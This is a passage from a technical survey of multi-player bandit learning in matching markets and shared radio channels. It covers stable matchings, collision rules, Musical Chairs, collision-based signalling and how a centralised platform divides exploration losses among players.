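# Collisions and Congestion Among Independent Learners in Matching Markets

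## How learners, partners and collisions are modelled

A matching market pairs up two groups of participants who care about whom they get, such as workers and employers, students and schools, or drivers and passengers. The classical theory goes back to a 1962 paper by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, and it assumes that everyone already knows how they rank the other side. That assumption often fails in online marketplaces. An employer cannot rank freelancers it has never hired, so it has to hire a few to learn how good they are. Other employers are trying out the same freelancers, and some will want the same person on the same day. Researchers study how much is lost to this competition, who bears the loss, and how the learners could interfere with each other less.

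Much of the work starts from the model that Liu, Mania and Jordan set out in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (2019), with labour platforms such as Upwork and TaskRabbit in mind. The N players are employers, each with a steady stream of similar small jobs to hand out. The K arms, named after the lever of a slot machine, are freelancers. In every round, each player approaches one arm. A player who gets the arm receives a reward, a number that measures how well the freelancer did the job. Rewards are noisy because the same freelancer does better on some days than on others, so the player tries to learn the mean.

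Each arm has a ranking of the players. A freelancer, for example, can do one job at a time and takes the offer they like best, perhaps for the pay or because the work is familiar. Where the arm is a resource rather than a person, the ranking records which players are better at securing it. Most papers assume that N is no larger than K, so that there are enough arms for every player, and that only the players have anything to learn. Li, Wang and Kong (2025), in *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, treat this one-sided uncertainty as the basic case. Some newer work drops this assumption. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026), both firms and applicants have only estimated preference lists, which they update as they go.

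### One employer without rivals

Without competitors, the learning problem is the multi-armed bandit problem. A single player picks one of K arms in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Exploration means trying an arm to learn its value, and it takes up rounds in which the player could have picked the arm that currently looks best. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is T times the mean reward of the best arm minus the expected total reward of the player's method.

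Always hiring whoever has the best average so far works badly, because a good freelancer who does the first job poorly may never get a second, and the learner then loses out in every later round. Boursier and Perchet (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* that this greedy rule generally leads to regret that grows in proportion to T.

The standard remedy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The player adds to each arm's average a margin for what it does not yet know, and picks the arm with the highest total. In the version that Liu, Mania and Jordan use, the bound in round t for an arm the player has obtained n times is

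average reward so far + √(3 log t / 2n)

with an infinite bound for an arm the player has never had. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one freelancer has an average of 0.6 from 900 jobs, and another has 0.5 from 100 jobs. The margins are about 0.11 and 0.32, so the bounds are 0.71 and 0.82, and the player hires the second freelancer. If that one really is worse, further jobs will shrink the margin until the bound drops below its rival's.

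How long this takes depends on the gap, Δ, between the two means. Unless the samples are unlucky, the worse arm can rank first only while its margin exceeds Δ/2. Solving for n gives at most about 6 log T / Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is at most about 6 log T / Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is roughly 5,500 tries and a regret of 550. Over 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 690, only a quarter more for ten times as many rounds. Boursier and Perchet cite a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins that no method that does reasonably well on every instance can have regret that grows more slowly than log T.

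### Stable matchings

Several players may all want the same arm, so the literature uses stability as the benchmark instead of each player's best arm. A player and an arm form a blocking pair if they prefer each other to their current partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs.

Liu, Mania and Jordan give a small market that shows how this works. Its preferences, most preferred first, are as follows.

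| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

The matching that pairs p1 with a3, p2 with a2 and p3 with a1 is unstable. Player p3 prefers a3 to a1, and a3 ranks p3 first, so p3 and a3 block the matching.

The Gale-Shapley algorithm finds a stable matching. Each player without a partner proposes to the arm it likes best among those that have not yet rejected it. Each arm provisionally keeps the best proposer it has had and rejects the rest, and this continues until there are no more rejections. The outcome is stable because any arm that a player prefers to its own match has already rejected that player for one the arm ranks higher, and an arm only replaces a provisional partner with one it ranks higher still.

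In this market the players' first choices are all different, so the algorithm stops after one round of proposals, with p1 at a1, p2 at a2 and p3 at a3. The arms' first choices also differ, so if the arms propose instead, the result is p1 with a2, p2 with a1 and p3 with a3. This matching is also stable. Players p1 and p2 would prefer to swap, but a1 and a2 each already have the player they prefer most. Of the two stable matchings, the first is player-optimal, meaning that every player gets the best arm it has in any stable matching, and the second is player-pessimal, meaning that every player gets the worst. Gale-Shapley always gives the proposing side its best stable matching and the other side its worst.

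Changing one player's preferences shows how the rejections work. Suppose p3 likes a1 best and a3 second. Then p1 and p3 both propose to a1, which keeps p3. Player p1 then proposes to a2, which drops p2 for p1. Player p2 proposes to a1, which drops p3 for p2, and p3 ends up with a3. Proposing to a1 gained p3 nothing, but it left p1 and p2 with their second choices. These preferences allow only one stable matching.

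### Regret against a stable partner

A player's stable regret is the total reward it would have received with its stable partner in every round, minus the total reward it can expect to receive. Because a market may have several stable matchings, stable regret has two versions, one relative to the player-optimal matching and one to the player-pessimal matching.

In the market shown in the table, suppose a first choice is worth 0.9 per round on average, a second choice 0.6 and a third 0.3. If p1 spends 1,000 rounds with a2, its regret is 300 against the player-optimal matching and zero against the player-pessimal one. An algorithm that guarantees low pessimal regret can therefore still leave a player with optimal regret that grows steadily. Pessimal regret can also be negative, which never happens to a lone bandit player. If p1 spends the 1,000 rounds with a1 instead, its pessimal regret is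 −300. The distinction may matter less in practice. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, observe that the two measures tend to coincide in many real markets, and they always do when all arms rank the players alike.

### Two kinds of collision

When two or more players approach the same arm in the same round, they collide. What happens next depends on the setting.

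When two devices transmit at the same time on a radio channel, neither message gets through. This is an all-lose collision, in which every player involved earns zero. The market model has priority collisions, in which the arm serves the player it ranks highest and only the others earn zero. The two lines of work also usually measure performance differently. Work on radio channels mostly compares the players' total reward with the largest total that any assignment could give, while work on markets tracks each player's own stable regret. But the collision rule does not determine the measure. Lin (2025), in *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets*, studies players who each own a house and look for a better one. Collisions are all-lose because houses have no preferences, yet Lin measures each player's regret against the allocation that no group of owners could improve on by trading among themselves.

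When ten players independently choose among ten arms at random, the share who find a partner depends heavily on the collision rule. Under all-lose collisions, a player succeeds only if none of the nine others chooses the same arm, which has probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. (Liu, Mania and Jordan use the general form, (1 − 1/K)^(N−1) for N players and K arms, to analyse players who explore in random order.) Under priority collisions, an arm stays idle only if all ten players miss it, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Every other arm serves exactly one player, so on average about 65% of the players find a partner. As the market grows with equal numbers on both sides, the two success rates settle near 37% and 63%.

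Win rates can vary widely around the 65% average. If all ten arms rank the players in the same order, the top player always wins, the next wins 90% of the time, and the bottom player wins 39% of the time. The bottom player would win just as often if every player in a collision lost, so the priority rule doesn't help that player.

### What a collision costs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues split a player's regret into two parts, which come from two different kinds of bad round:

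stable regret ≤ (value of the stable partner) × (expected rounds with no partner) + the sum, over all worse arms, of (gap to the stable partner) × (expected rounds with that arm)

The formula is an inequality because it ignores rounds with an arm better than the stable partner, and those rounds lower the regret. It weights a collision more heavily than a match with a worse arm. If the stable partner is worth 0.9 and the next arm 0.8, a round with the next arm adds 0.1 to the regret, while a round lost to a collision adds 0.9, as much as nine rounds with the next arm.

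A rival's exploration can hurt a player more than the player's own exploration does. A lone player may need on the order of log T / Δ² rounds to tell two arms apart, but it loses only Δ in each of those rounds, so its regret is of order log T / Δ. If a higher-ranked rival is exploring the player's stable partner and the player keeps choosing that arm, the player loses the arm's whole value in each collision. The rival's learning can therefore add regret of order log T / Δ², which is about ten times worse when the gap is 0.1. The player would do better to choose another arm in those rounds, but it usually cannot tell which rounds those are. Li, Wang and Kong attribute the two terms in the known lower bound on regret to a player's own exploration and its unavoidable collisions with others who are exploring.

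In the market model, an employer that loses a collision never sees the freelancer's work, so it also learns nothing about the quality of that work in that round. In the ten-by-ten example with all-lose collisions, a player must approach an arm about 258 times to get 100 samples of it. Under priority collisions with a common ranking, the lowest-ranked player also needs about 258 approaches, while the highest-ranked player needs only 100. Once the higher-ranked players have settled on the arms they like, a low-ranked player may get almost no samples of those arms.

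UCB makes matters worse if a player applies it without regard to the other players. The confidence margin for an arm shrinks only when the player gets the arm, not when it tries and fails. If the player keeps losing at an arm, the margin widens slightly as t grows, so the player keeps going back.

If a player loses a collision and can see who won, it learns that the arm ranks the winner higher. Liu, Ruan and colleagues point out that players who don't initially know the arms' rankings can learn them this way, with at most KN² extra collisions.

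### What players can see, and who does the matching

Results in this field depend heavily on what a player observes at the end of a round, and two papers with similar titles may make quite different assumptions about this.

The most generous assumption is that every player sees all the matches. In the model of Liu, Ruan and colleagues, players see who won each arm, though not the reward, and also know which rivals each arm ranks above them. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (Wang and Li, 2025) also lets each player observe the whole matching, along with its own reward. A platform could publish all the matches, but an ordinary labour market would be unlikely to.

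A weaker assumption is that a player sees only its own outcome, that is, whether it lost a collision and, if not, what reward it got. *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2026) assumes even less. Its players see whether they were accepted or rejected, and see a reward only if accepted. They have no common clock and no list of who else is in the market.

The hardest case is when a player cannot tell a collision from a bad result. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi, 2018) studies this case for all-lose collisions. A positive reward means that the player was alone on the arm, but a zero may come from either a collision or a poor arm. In the ten-by-ten example, a player who chooses an arm that gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds and 0 otherwise will see a 1 only about 31% of the time. The player would see the same results from an arm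 that nobody else chooses and that gives a reward of 1 in 31% of rounds.

Radio research also includes settings with no counterpart in hiring. Boursier and Perchet describe devices that can sense the state of a channel before they transmit. When these devices collide, they lose the reward but still learn about the channel's quality.

The other big difference between models is whether anyone coordinates the players. In a centralised market, each player sends a ranking of the arms to a platform, which assigns the matches so that no collisions occur. If the platform rotates ten players through ten arms, all ten get a partner and a sample in every round, compared with an average of 3.9 or 6.5 when they choose at random. The platform can also run Gale-Shapley on the rankings it receives. Players still interfere with each other, because each player's assignment depends on the rankings the others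 send, including any mistakes in them.

In a decentralised market, each player decides for itself based on what it has seen. Liu, Mania and Jordan note that players can run Gale-Shapley without a platform by all proposing at once and treating each lost collision as a rejection. But they first need decent estimates, which they have to get while competing for samples. Li, Wang and Kong consider the centralised setting rare in practice and hard to achieve in large markets. Most research has studied the decentralised setting. That focus seems right for freelancing sites, where employers choose for themselves, but less so for ride-hailing, where the company often assigns the driver.

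## Simulated dating and shared radio channels, 2005 to 2019

Well before the 2019 matching model, researchers were studying learners that interfere with one another. One line of work began with dating, where both sides have preferences, and the other with radio channels, which have no preferences.

### A simulated dating market

Das and Kamenica (2005), in *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*, simulated five women and five men dating one another. The best man was worth 10 to every woman, the next 9, and so on down to 6, and the same values applied to the women. Neither side knew these values at the start, so both had to learn them from dates, which gave each person the other's value plus random noise. Because everyone shared the same tastes, the only stable matching paired the best man with the best woman, the second with the second, and so on.

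The simulations compared three ways of arranging the dates. In the first, everyone submitted a ranking each round and a matchmaker ran Gale-Shapley on the rankings. Under the simultaneous rule, each woman asked one man, and each man chose among the women who had asked him, as if by email. Under the sequential rule, the offers came one at a time, as if by phone, and he had to answer each before he knew of the next. Under both of these rules, a woman whose offer failed spent the round alone. These failures are priority collisions in which the men were still learning their own priorities.

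People usually took the option that looked best but sometimes chose at random. Without a matchmaker, a woman judged each man by his estimated value times her estimated chance that he would accept. The probability of a random choice in round t was ε^(t/1000), so a larger ε made exploration last longer. With ε = 0.1, the probability fell to 1% by round 2,000, while with ε = 0.9 it was still 35% in round 10,000. The table shows the share of 500 runs, each of 30,000 rounds, that settled into the stable matching.

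| ε | Gale-Shapley | Simultaneous offers | Sequential offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99.8% | 22.4% |

Noise in the dates explains little of the instability. When Das and Kamenica quadrupled the noise, with simultaneous offers and ε = 0.4, the share of stable runs fell only from 66% to 60%. They attributed most of the instability to the estimated chances of acceptance, which kept shifting as other people learned.

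In one run, the second-best man started with the best woman and refused everyone else, so the other women learned not to ask him. Then the best woman discovered she could do better and left. The other men each moved up one place, and the second-best man ended up with the worst woman. Three of the other women would have preferred him to the men they had, and he would have preferred any of them to the worst woman, but they had stopped asking. A woman could not get stuck this way, because the women made the offers.

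With simultaneous offers and ε = 0.1, instability helped the lowest-ranked woman, who gained 0.69 per round compared with the stable matching, and hurt every other woman.

Optimism made stability more likely. In a further test with sequential offers, people at first overestimated their chances with everyone, and this overestimate shrank to zero over the run. They kept trying for better partners and settled for partners at their own level only as their optimism faded, so they lost a good deal of reward. Their chance of stability fell as the exploration rate ε rose to 0.6, then began to recover at higher rates.

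These results come from one small market with a single shared ranking. Das and Kamenica did not prove anything about how quickly learners settle or how much they lose before they do. Algorithms with guarantees for learning on both sides came much later.

### Radio channels without a controller

The holder of a radio licence has priority on its band, but many bands are idle much of the time. Other devices, called secondary users, can look for an idle channel and transmit on it. They don't know beforehand which channels are free most often, and when two or more of them transmit on the same channel at once, all of their transmissions fail.

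In the basic model, a given channel is equally good for every device. Total reward is therefore highest when the N devices fill the N best channels, regardless of which device gets which. That maximum is the benchmark for regret here.

Each device could run UCB on its own. Boursier and Perchet report in their survey that this does well on average in simulations, but in some runs the regret appears to grow in proportion to T. Researchers therefore looked for rules that would spread the devices across channels.

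Liu and Zhao (2009), in *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players*, had players take turns on the best arms. With two players, one aims for the best arm in odd rounds and the second-best in even rounds, while the other does the reverse. Each player picks its starting point in the rotation at random, and picks again if it collides during a full cycle. Anandkumar, Michael and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed Algorithms for Learning and Cognitive Medium Access with Logarithmic Regret*, had players settle on separate channels. Each player chooses at random among the N channels with the highest upper confidence bounds, and chooses again after a collision.

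Both methods have total regret of order log T if the players know N. Anandkumar and colleagues gave a second method that estimates N when it is unknown, but its regret grows slightly faster. Rotating and settling divide the channels differently. If one channel is free 90% of the time and another 50%, two players who rotate each get a free channel 70% of the time on average. If they settle, one gets 90% and the other 50%, although both started with the same chance of getting the better channel.

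Bandit learning has also worked on real radio equipment. Boursier and Perchet describe a trial in Rennes, France, in which a device ran UCB over three channels. After 129 transmissions, it had twice the transmission rate of devices that chose at random. The trial involved a single learning device, so it provides little evidence about many devices learning at once.

### Musical Chairs

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) gave a simple method, Musical Chairs, for players who cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are. Each player first chooses arms at random for T₀ rounds, recording its rewards and counting its collisions, C.

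The player has now measured its chance of being alone on an arm, (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), because it was alone in a share 1 − C/T₀ of the rounds. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

estimated N = 1 + log(1 − C/T₀) / log(1 − 1/K)

rounded to the nearest whole number. Rosenski and colleagues simulated six players and ten arms with T₀ = 3,000. The chance of being alone is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a player should expect about 1,230 collisions. Suppose it counts 1,250. The formula gives 1 + log(0.583)/log(0.9), which is 6.1, and the player correctly concludes that there are six players. Any count from 1,133 to 1,319 would have given the same answer, and a count outside that range has a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

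Each player now ranks the arms by average reward and keeps the best six. It picks one of the six at random each round until it is alone on an arm, then stays there permanently. In the first such round, each player has a (5/6)⁵ chance of being alone, about 40%, so an average of about 2.4 players settle. When only one player has yet to settle, it finds the free arm with probability 1/6 per round and needs six rounds on average. A settled player stays on its arm even if another player picks it, although both earn nothing in that round.

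Once all the players are seated on the right arms, regret stops growing. The bound is NT₀ + 2e²N², which here is 18,000 for the learning rounds plus about 530 for the seating, however long the game lasts. This is consistent with the log T limit for lone learners because the bound holds only if every player ranks the arms correctly and estimates N correctly. If one player fails, regret can keep growing indefinitely. Reducing the chance of failure to 1/T requires a learning phase whose length grows with log T.

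The players must also know roughly how far apart the Nth and (N+1)th arms are, since that determines how long they need to learn. The formula for T₀ is very conservative. For ten arms, a gap of 0.05 and a 90% chance of success, it gives about 530,000 rounds. In the simulations 3,000 were usually enough, because six arms drawn at random tend to be separated from the rest by more than 0.05.

Rosenski and colleagues also considered players who come and go. In MEGA, an earlier method by Avner and Mannor, players explore less over time and avoid arms where they have collided. If one player has settled on the better of two arms when a second arrives, the newcomer collides whenever it tries that arm and never learns what the arm is worth. By the time the first player leaves, the newcomer has almost stopped exploring, and it may stay on the worse arm indefinitely. The second-best man in the dating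 simulation was similarly harmed by what others had learned while he was unavailable. To address this problem, Rosenski and colleagues restart Musical Chairs at regular intervals on a shared clock. Regret then grows with √(xT), where x is the number of arrivals and departures. The restarts are wasteful over short horizons, and MEGA did better in a simulation of 500,000 rounds.

Musical Chairs is still in use. In *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) apply it to players with a continuous range of choices, such as drones that each need a separate area to survey. They prove that N players settle on separate choices in an average number of rounds proportional to N.

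### Collisions as a signal

Under Musical Chairs, every player learns about every arm by itself. Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, showed that players can pool their samples, as a central planner would, by colliding on purpose. Their result showed that two published lower bounds, one of them by Liu and Zhao, were wrong. Those bounds had supported the view, held for years, that players without a planner must have about N times as much regret as players with one.

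Their method starts with Musical Chairs over all K arms. The players next move through the arms in a fixed pattern in which any two players collide exactly once, at a moment that depends on where they started. From these collisions, each player works out how many others there are and its own place in the order. The players then alternate between exploring and exchanging results. While exploring, they step through the arms in a staggered cycle so that they never collide. Each exploration phase gives every arm still under consideration twice as many tries as the previous phase did.

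Suppose player 1 has tried an arm 15 times and 11 of those tries earned a reward of 1. In binary, 11 is 1011. Player 2 stays on its own arm for four rounds. In each round, player 1 joins it to send a 1 or stays away to send a 0, starting with the rightmost digit. Player 2 observes collisions in the first, second and fourth rounds, so it adds 1 + 2 + 8 and gets 11.

With six players and ten arms, a full exchange takes 300 such messages, one for each arm and each ordered pair of players. At four rounds per message, the exchange takes 1,200 rounds, while the exploration phase it reports on lasts 80. But each message grows by one digit when the exploration phase doubles. Nine phases later, if all the arms are still active, the players explore for about 41,000 rounds and need 3,900 to exchange results.

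Over a long enough horizon, the regret from communication becomes negligible, and the regret from exploration matches the central planner's up to a constant factor. The earlier lower bounds failed because their proofs ignored what players can learn from a collision. Communication still matters in large networks because the regret it adds grows with N³, which is 216 for six players and a million for a hundred. By comparison, log T is only about 14 after a million rounds.

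Later versions reduced this overhead. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes a method called DPE1, in which one leader does all the exploring and tells the others where to play. DPE1's regret matches the planner's exactly in the long run. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, divide the exploration evenly among the players. Players send results only when their estimates have become noticeably more precise, and they send only the change since the last message. The communication overhead grows with log log T, which barely increases as T grows.

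### When players cannot see collisions

Boursier and Perchet raised the main objection to SIC-MMAB themselves, and described the method as "hacking" the model. Radio researchers had ruled out communication because it uses devices' time and energy, and SIC-MMAB brings it back through a loophole in the model. It also needs all the players to start together and stay synchronised, which real radios don't do. Boursier and Perchet concluded that assuming synchronised players in effect lets them communicate, and that the field should drop the assumption. Some methods for matching markets now use the same trick anyway.

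They proposed a second algorithm for players who arrive at different times and see only their own rewards. A player explores at random until it is confident which free arm is best, then tries to occupy that arm. While everyone explores, collisions reduce the apparent value of all arms by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With six players on ten arms, the factor is 0.59, and arms worth 0.8 and 0.6 appear to be worth 0.47 and 0.35. An occupied arm gives the other players only zeros, so they soon give up on it. Regret still grows only with log T, but depends on 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ. Lugosi and Mehrabian had obtained a similar bound with a version of Musical Chairs, but for players who start together and know N.

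Synchronised players can still signal to each other when collisions are hidden. A sender can keep pulling the receiver's arm until the run of zeros is too long to be chance. If the arm normally pays 1 half the time, 20 zeros in a row have a probability of about one in a million. On an arm that pays 5% of the time, the same confidence takes about 270 rounds. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) avoids weak arms by having the players first agree on one good arm. They then play Musical Chairs for turns on that arm, so they don't need to sample the weak ones.

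### Playing without any collisions

Another reply to the objection is to do without both signals and collisions. Two players could agree beforehand on which arms to play, depending on which two of arms a, b and c look best.

| Best two arms | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | c |
| b and c | b | c |

The players can collide when b is clearly best and a and c are nearly tied. Player 1 may think the best two arms are b and c while player 2 thinks they are a and b, and then both play b. Any other way of assigning the best two arms also leads to a collision in some cases.

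Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, solved this case by adding a buffer zone in which the players accept a worse pair of arms. In this example, a player whose estimates of a and c are nearly equal could follow a fourth rule, under which player 1 plays a, player 2 plays c, and nobody plays b, the best arm. These choices don't collide with those of either neighbouring rule, so the players avoid collisions as long as their estimates are close, even if only one of them is in the zone.

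*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extended the idea to any number of players and arms. The players use a public source of randomness, such as the weather, to place the buffer zones, so any given market is unlikely to fall in one. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the players never collide. Regret is of order NK^(11/2)√(T log T) however small the gaps between arms are, whereas bounds with the gap Δ in the denominator become useless as Δ shrinks.

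This shows that low regret doesn't depend on the loophole, but the method is far from practical. With ten arms, K^(11/2) is about 316,000, so if the bound's omitted constant is 1, the bound drops below the largest possible loss, NT, only after about three trillion rounds. The players must also know N and agree in advance on who is player 1 and who is player 2.

### Rewards that change arbitrarily

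These results all assume that each arm's mean reward stays the same. The worst case for channels whose quality keeps changing is an adversary that sets every reward in advance, which can also block signals by holding an arm at zero. In 2020 Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke found methods for this setting that work when players cannot see collisions, with regret of order T^(3/4) for two players and T^(1−1/(2N)) for N players. They conjectured that even two players could not do better than T^(2/3) without shared randomness.

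Gan (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*. Gan's method has regret of order N^(3/2)√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. For six players and a million rounds, the T factor alone falls from about 316,000 to 1,000.

Gan's players still collide on purpose. The receiver ignores zeros and learns only from positive rewards, because a positive reward means the sender stayed away in that round. The message and a schedule known to both determine when the sender stays away, so each positive reward rules out about half of the remaining possible messages. The adversary can delay a message by holding rewards at zero, but then the players have no reward to lose in those rounds. They also need few messages, because one player explores while the rest seldom change arms.

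The method requires a common clock, numbered players and rewards that don't react to what the players do. It also uses a public table with about T^(9/2) entries, or 10²⁷ for a million rounds, which makes it impractical as it stands. It shows that hiding collisions does little to prevent signalling, because players who share a clock can communicate even when an adversary controls the rewards.

### Selfish players and indifferent arms

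All these methods rely on every player following the agreed procedure. A selfish player could occupy the best arm from the start, or send false figures under SIC-MMAB to keep others away from it. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes versions in which players who detect a deviation switch to a strategy that punishes everyone. In these versions, a player who deviates alone gains little, at most an amount of order log T. The threat does not deter jammers, who aim to do damage. Unless jammers are limited in what they can do, the other players' losses can be enormous.

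Players' interests conflict even more when an arm is worth different amounts to different players. Suppose that player 1 values arms a and b at 0.9 and 0.8, and player 2 values them at 0.8 and 0.1. The highest total is 1.6, with player 1 on b and player 2 on a, although player 1 would rather have a. If the arms are radio channels, there is nothing more to consider. If they are freelancers, the matching is stable only if a prefers player 2. Otherwise player 1 and a form a blocking pair and can leave their assigned partners for each other. The channel model cannot represent a's preference, and a regret measure that adds up everyone's rewards cannot show what player 1 has given up.

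## The first matching model and the harm done by another player's error, 2019 to 2020

Liu, Mania and Jordan's model does take the arms' preferences into account. Most of their 2019 paper deals with centralised markets, where a platform that knows the arms' rankings assigns the matches. Players never collide in these markets, but one player's mistaken ranking of the arms can still change another player's match, and may harm that player instead of the one who made the mistake.

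### Rotating the players, then committing

One of the paper's two platforms uses explore-then-commit, which explores on a fixed schedule. For hK rounds it moves the players through the arms in a staggered cycle, so that each player samples every arm h times. The players then rank the arms by average reward, the platform runs Gale-Shapley once on those rankings, and each player keeps the resulting partner until round T.

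Most ranking errors are harmless here, because an error matters only if a player ranks a worse arm above its player-optimal partner. If no player does that, the true player-optimal matching is still stable under the submitted rankings. Gale-Shapley finds the best stable matching for the players, so each player gets its player-optimal partner or a better one.

After h samples of each arm, the chance that a given player makes this error with a given worse arm is at most exp(−hΔ²/4), if the noise has variance one. There are at most NK combinations of player and arm, so a player's expected regret against the player-optimal matching is at most

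h × (sum over all arms of the gap to its stable partner) + (T − hK) × (its largest gap) × NK exp(−hΔ²/4)

The first term is the regret from the rotation, and the second is the regret from committing to a wrong matching. Setting h to (4/Δ²) log(1 + TΔ²N/4) keeps both small and gives regret of order K log T / Δ². For ten players, ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, h is about 4,050, and the rotation takes 4% of the game. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the same formula gives a rotation of 22,100 rounds, which is longer than the game.

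The platform needs T and Δ to choose h. It may know T, but Δ is harder to know. Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, point out that players who are unsure of their preferences can hardly report how far apart the arms are. The relevant Δ is also the smallest gap of any player in the market, so it affects even a player whose own arms are easy to tell apart.

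### A small gap for one player, a large loss for another

Liu, Mania and Jordan show this dependence with two players and two arms. Player p1 prefers a1, player p2 prefers a2, and both arms prefer p1. The only stable matching gives each player their favourite arm, so the players don't conflict once they know their own preferences.

Suppose p1's averages put the two arms in the wrong order after the rotation. Both players then propose to a2, which keeps p1, and p2 has to take a1 for the rest of the game, even if p2 has measured its own arms perfectly.

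Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the noise has variance one, and the gap is 0.01 for p1 and 1 for p2. If the platform rotates the players for half the game, each gets 2,500 samples of each arm, and p1 still has a 36% chance of ranking them wrongly. Player p2's expected loss is 2,500 during the rotation and about 1,800 after it, while p1, whose possible error causes the later loss, has an expected loss of about 43 over the whole game. A shorter rotation makes a wrong commitment more likely, and a longer one adds regret during the rotation itself. Player p2's expected regret is at least about 4,200 for any length of rotation.

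p1's gap of 0.01 equals 1/√T for this horizon. If T grows and p1's gap stays equal to 1/√T, p2's regret stays above 42% of T, so it grows linearly even though p2's own gap never changes.

A lone learner doesn't have this problem. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, regret over T rounds with two arms separated by a gap Δ is at most TΔ, so a learner who cannot tell two nearly equal arms apart loses little by choosing wrongly. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01, a lone learner can lose at most 100. For the same reason, a lone learner can manage without knowing the gap. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), exploring for about T^(2/3) rounds keeps regret on the order of T^(2/3) whatever the gap is.

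Liu, Mania and Jordan note that this guarantee fails in their market. Arms that p1 cannot distinguish are nearly equal in value to p1, but they may differ greatly in value to p2. A lone learner can also stop exploring once its results are clear enough, but the platform cannot apply such a rule because it receives only rankings, not rewards.

### Choosing who pays for exploration

With more players, a platform has some control over which of them bear the harm. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*, analyze this in markets where every arm ranks the players in the same known order. Their platform must give every player an arm in every round, and it observes the rewards, which Liu, Mania and Jordan's platform does not.

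One of their examples has three players, with p1 ranked first and p3 last.

| | Value of a1 | Value of a2 | Value of a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| p2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| p3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Everyone has a different favourite, so all the regret comes from learning. To be sure of the right matching, the platform has to try p1 with a2 and p2 with a3 about 200 log T times each. It has to try p1 with a3 only about 2 log T times, because that gap is wide.

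If the platform runs the two long trials at the same time, p3 is left with a1, which is worthless to it. If the platform runs them one after the other, p3 always has a3 or a2, which it values almost equally, but p2 has to take a1 while p1 tries a2. The regrets, as multiples of log T, are as follows.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trials together | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| Long trials in turn | 22 | 222 | 2.02 | 246.02 |

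Switching from one schedule to the other hardly changes the total loss, but it shifts nearly all of p3's loss to p2. Xu and colleagues also give methods that estimate the gaps during play and steer towards a chosen division of the loss.

### Upper confidence bounds in every round

On Liu, Mania and Jordan's other platform, players rank the arms by their upper confidence bounds in each round, and the platform runs Gale-Shapley on those rankings. This method has no exploration phase and doesn't require anyone to know T or Δ. Players who already know their preferences can report them from the start, whereas on the rotating platform they would still have to sample every arm.

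The argument for low regret begins with a round in which the matching is unstable under the true preferences. Some player is then matched with arm a′ but truly prefers arm a, and a prefers that player to its current partner. The platform only produces matchings that are stable under the submitted rankings, so the player must have ranked a′ above a by mistake. The match gives the player a sample of the arm it overrated, which shrinks the margin for that arm. As with a lone UCB learner, each such mistake can happen only about 5 + 6 log T / Δ² times.

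Adding up the possible mistakes gives regret of order NK log T / Δ². This guarantee is weaker than the rotating platform's in two ways. Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms for any player, including arms that the player would not get in a stable matching, and the regret is measured only against the player-pessimal matching.

The constants are also large. With ten players, ten arms and a gap of 0.1, the general bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million rounds. But if every player's favourite arm also ranks that player first, the bound is much lower, the same as for a learner with no rivals.

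The two-player market is not one of those, and UCB does not protect p2 there. Liu, Mania and Jordan simulated this market over 400 rounds, with p2's arms worth 0 and 1 and noise of variance one. They averaged 100 runs for each of several values of p1's gap, and p2's regret rose as the gap shrank. If p1's arms were exactly equal, p1 would spend about half its time on each, and p2's regret would be about 200.

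### An error that never gets corrected

Liu, Mania and Jordan use the three-player market in the first section's table to show that the restriction to the player-pessimal matching is not just a limit of the proof. In that market, the player-optimal matching gives every player its favourite arm.

Now p3 mistakenly ranks a1 above a3, while p1 and p2 rank the arms correctly. Gale-Shapley runs as it did when p3 really liked a1 best. Player p3 proposes to a1, which rejects p1. Player p1 then proposes to a2, which rejects p2, and p2 proposes to a1, which rejects p3. Player p3 then goes to a3, the same arm it would have got with a correct ranking, but p1 and p2 end up with each other's best arm.

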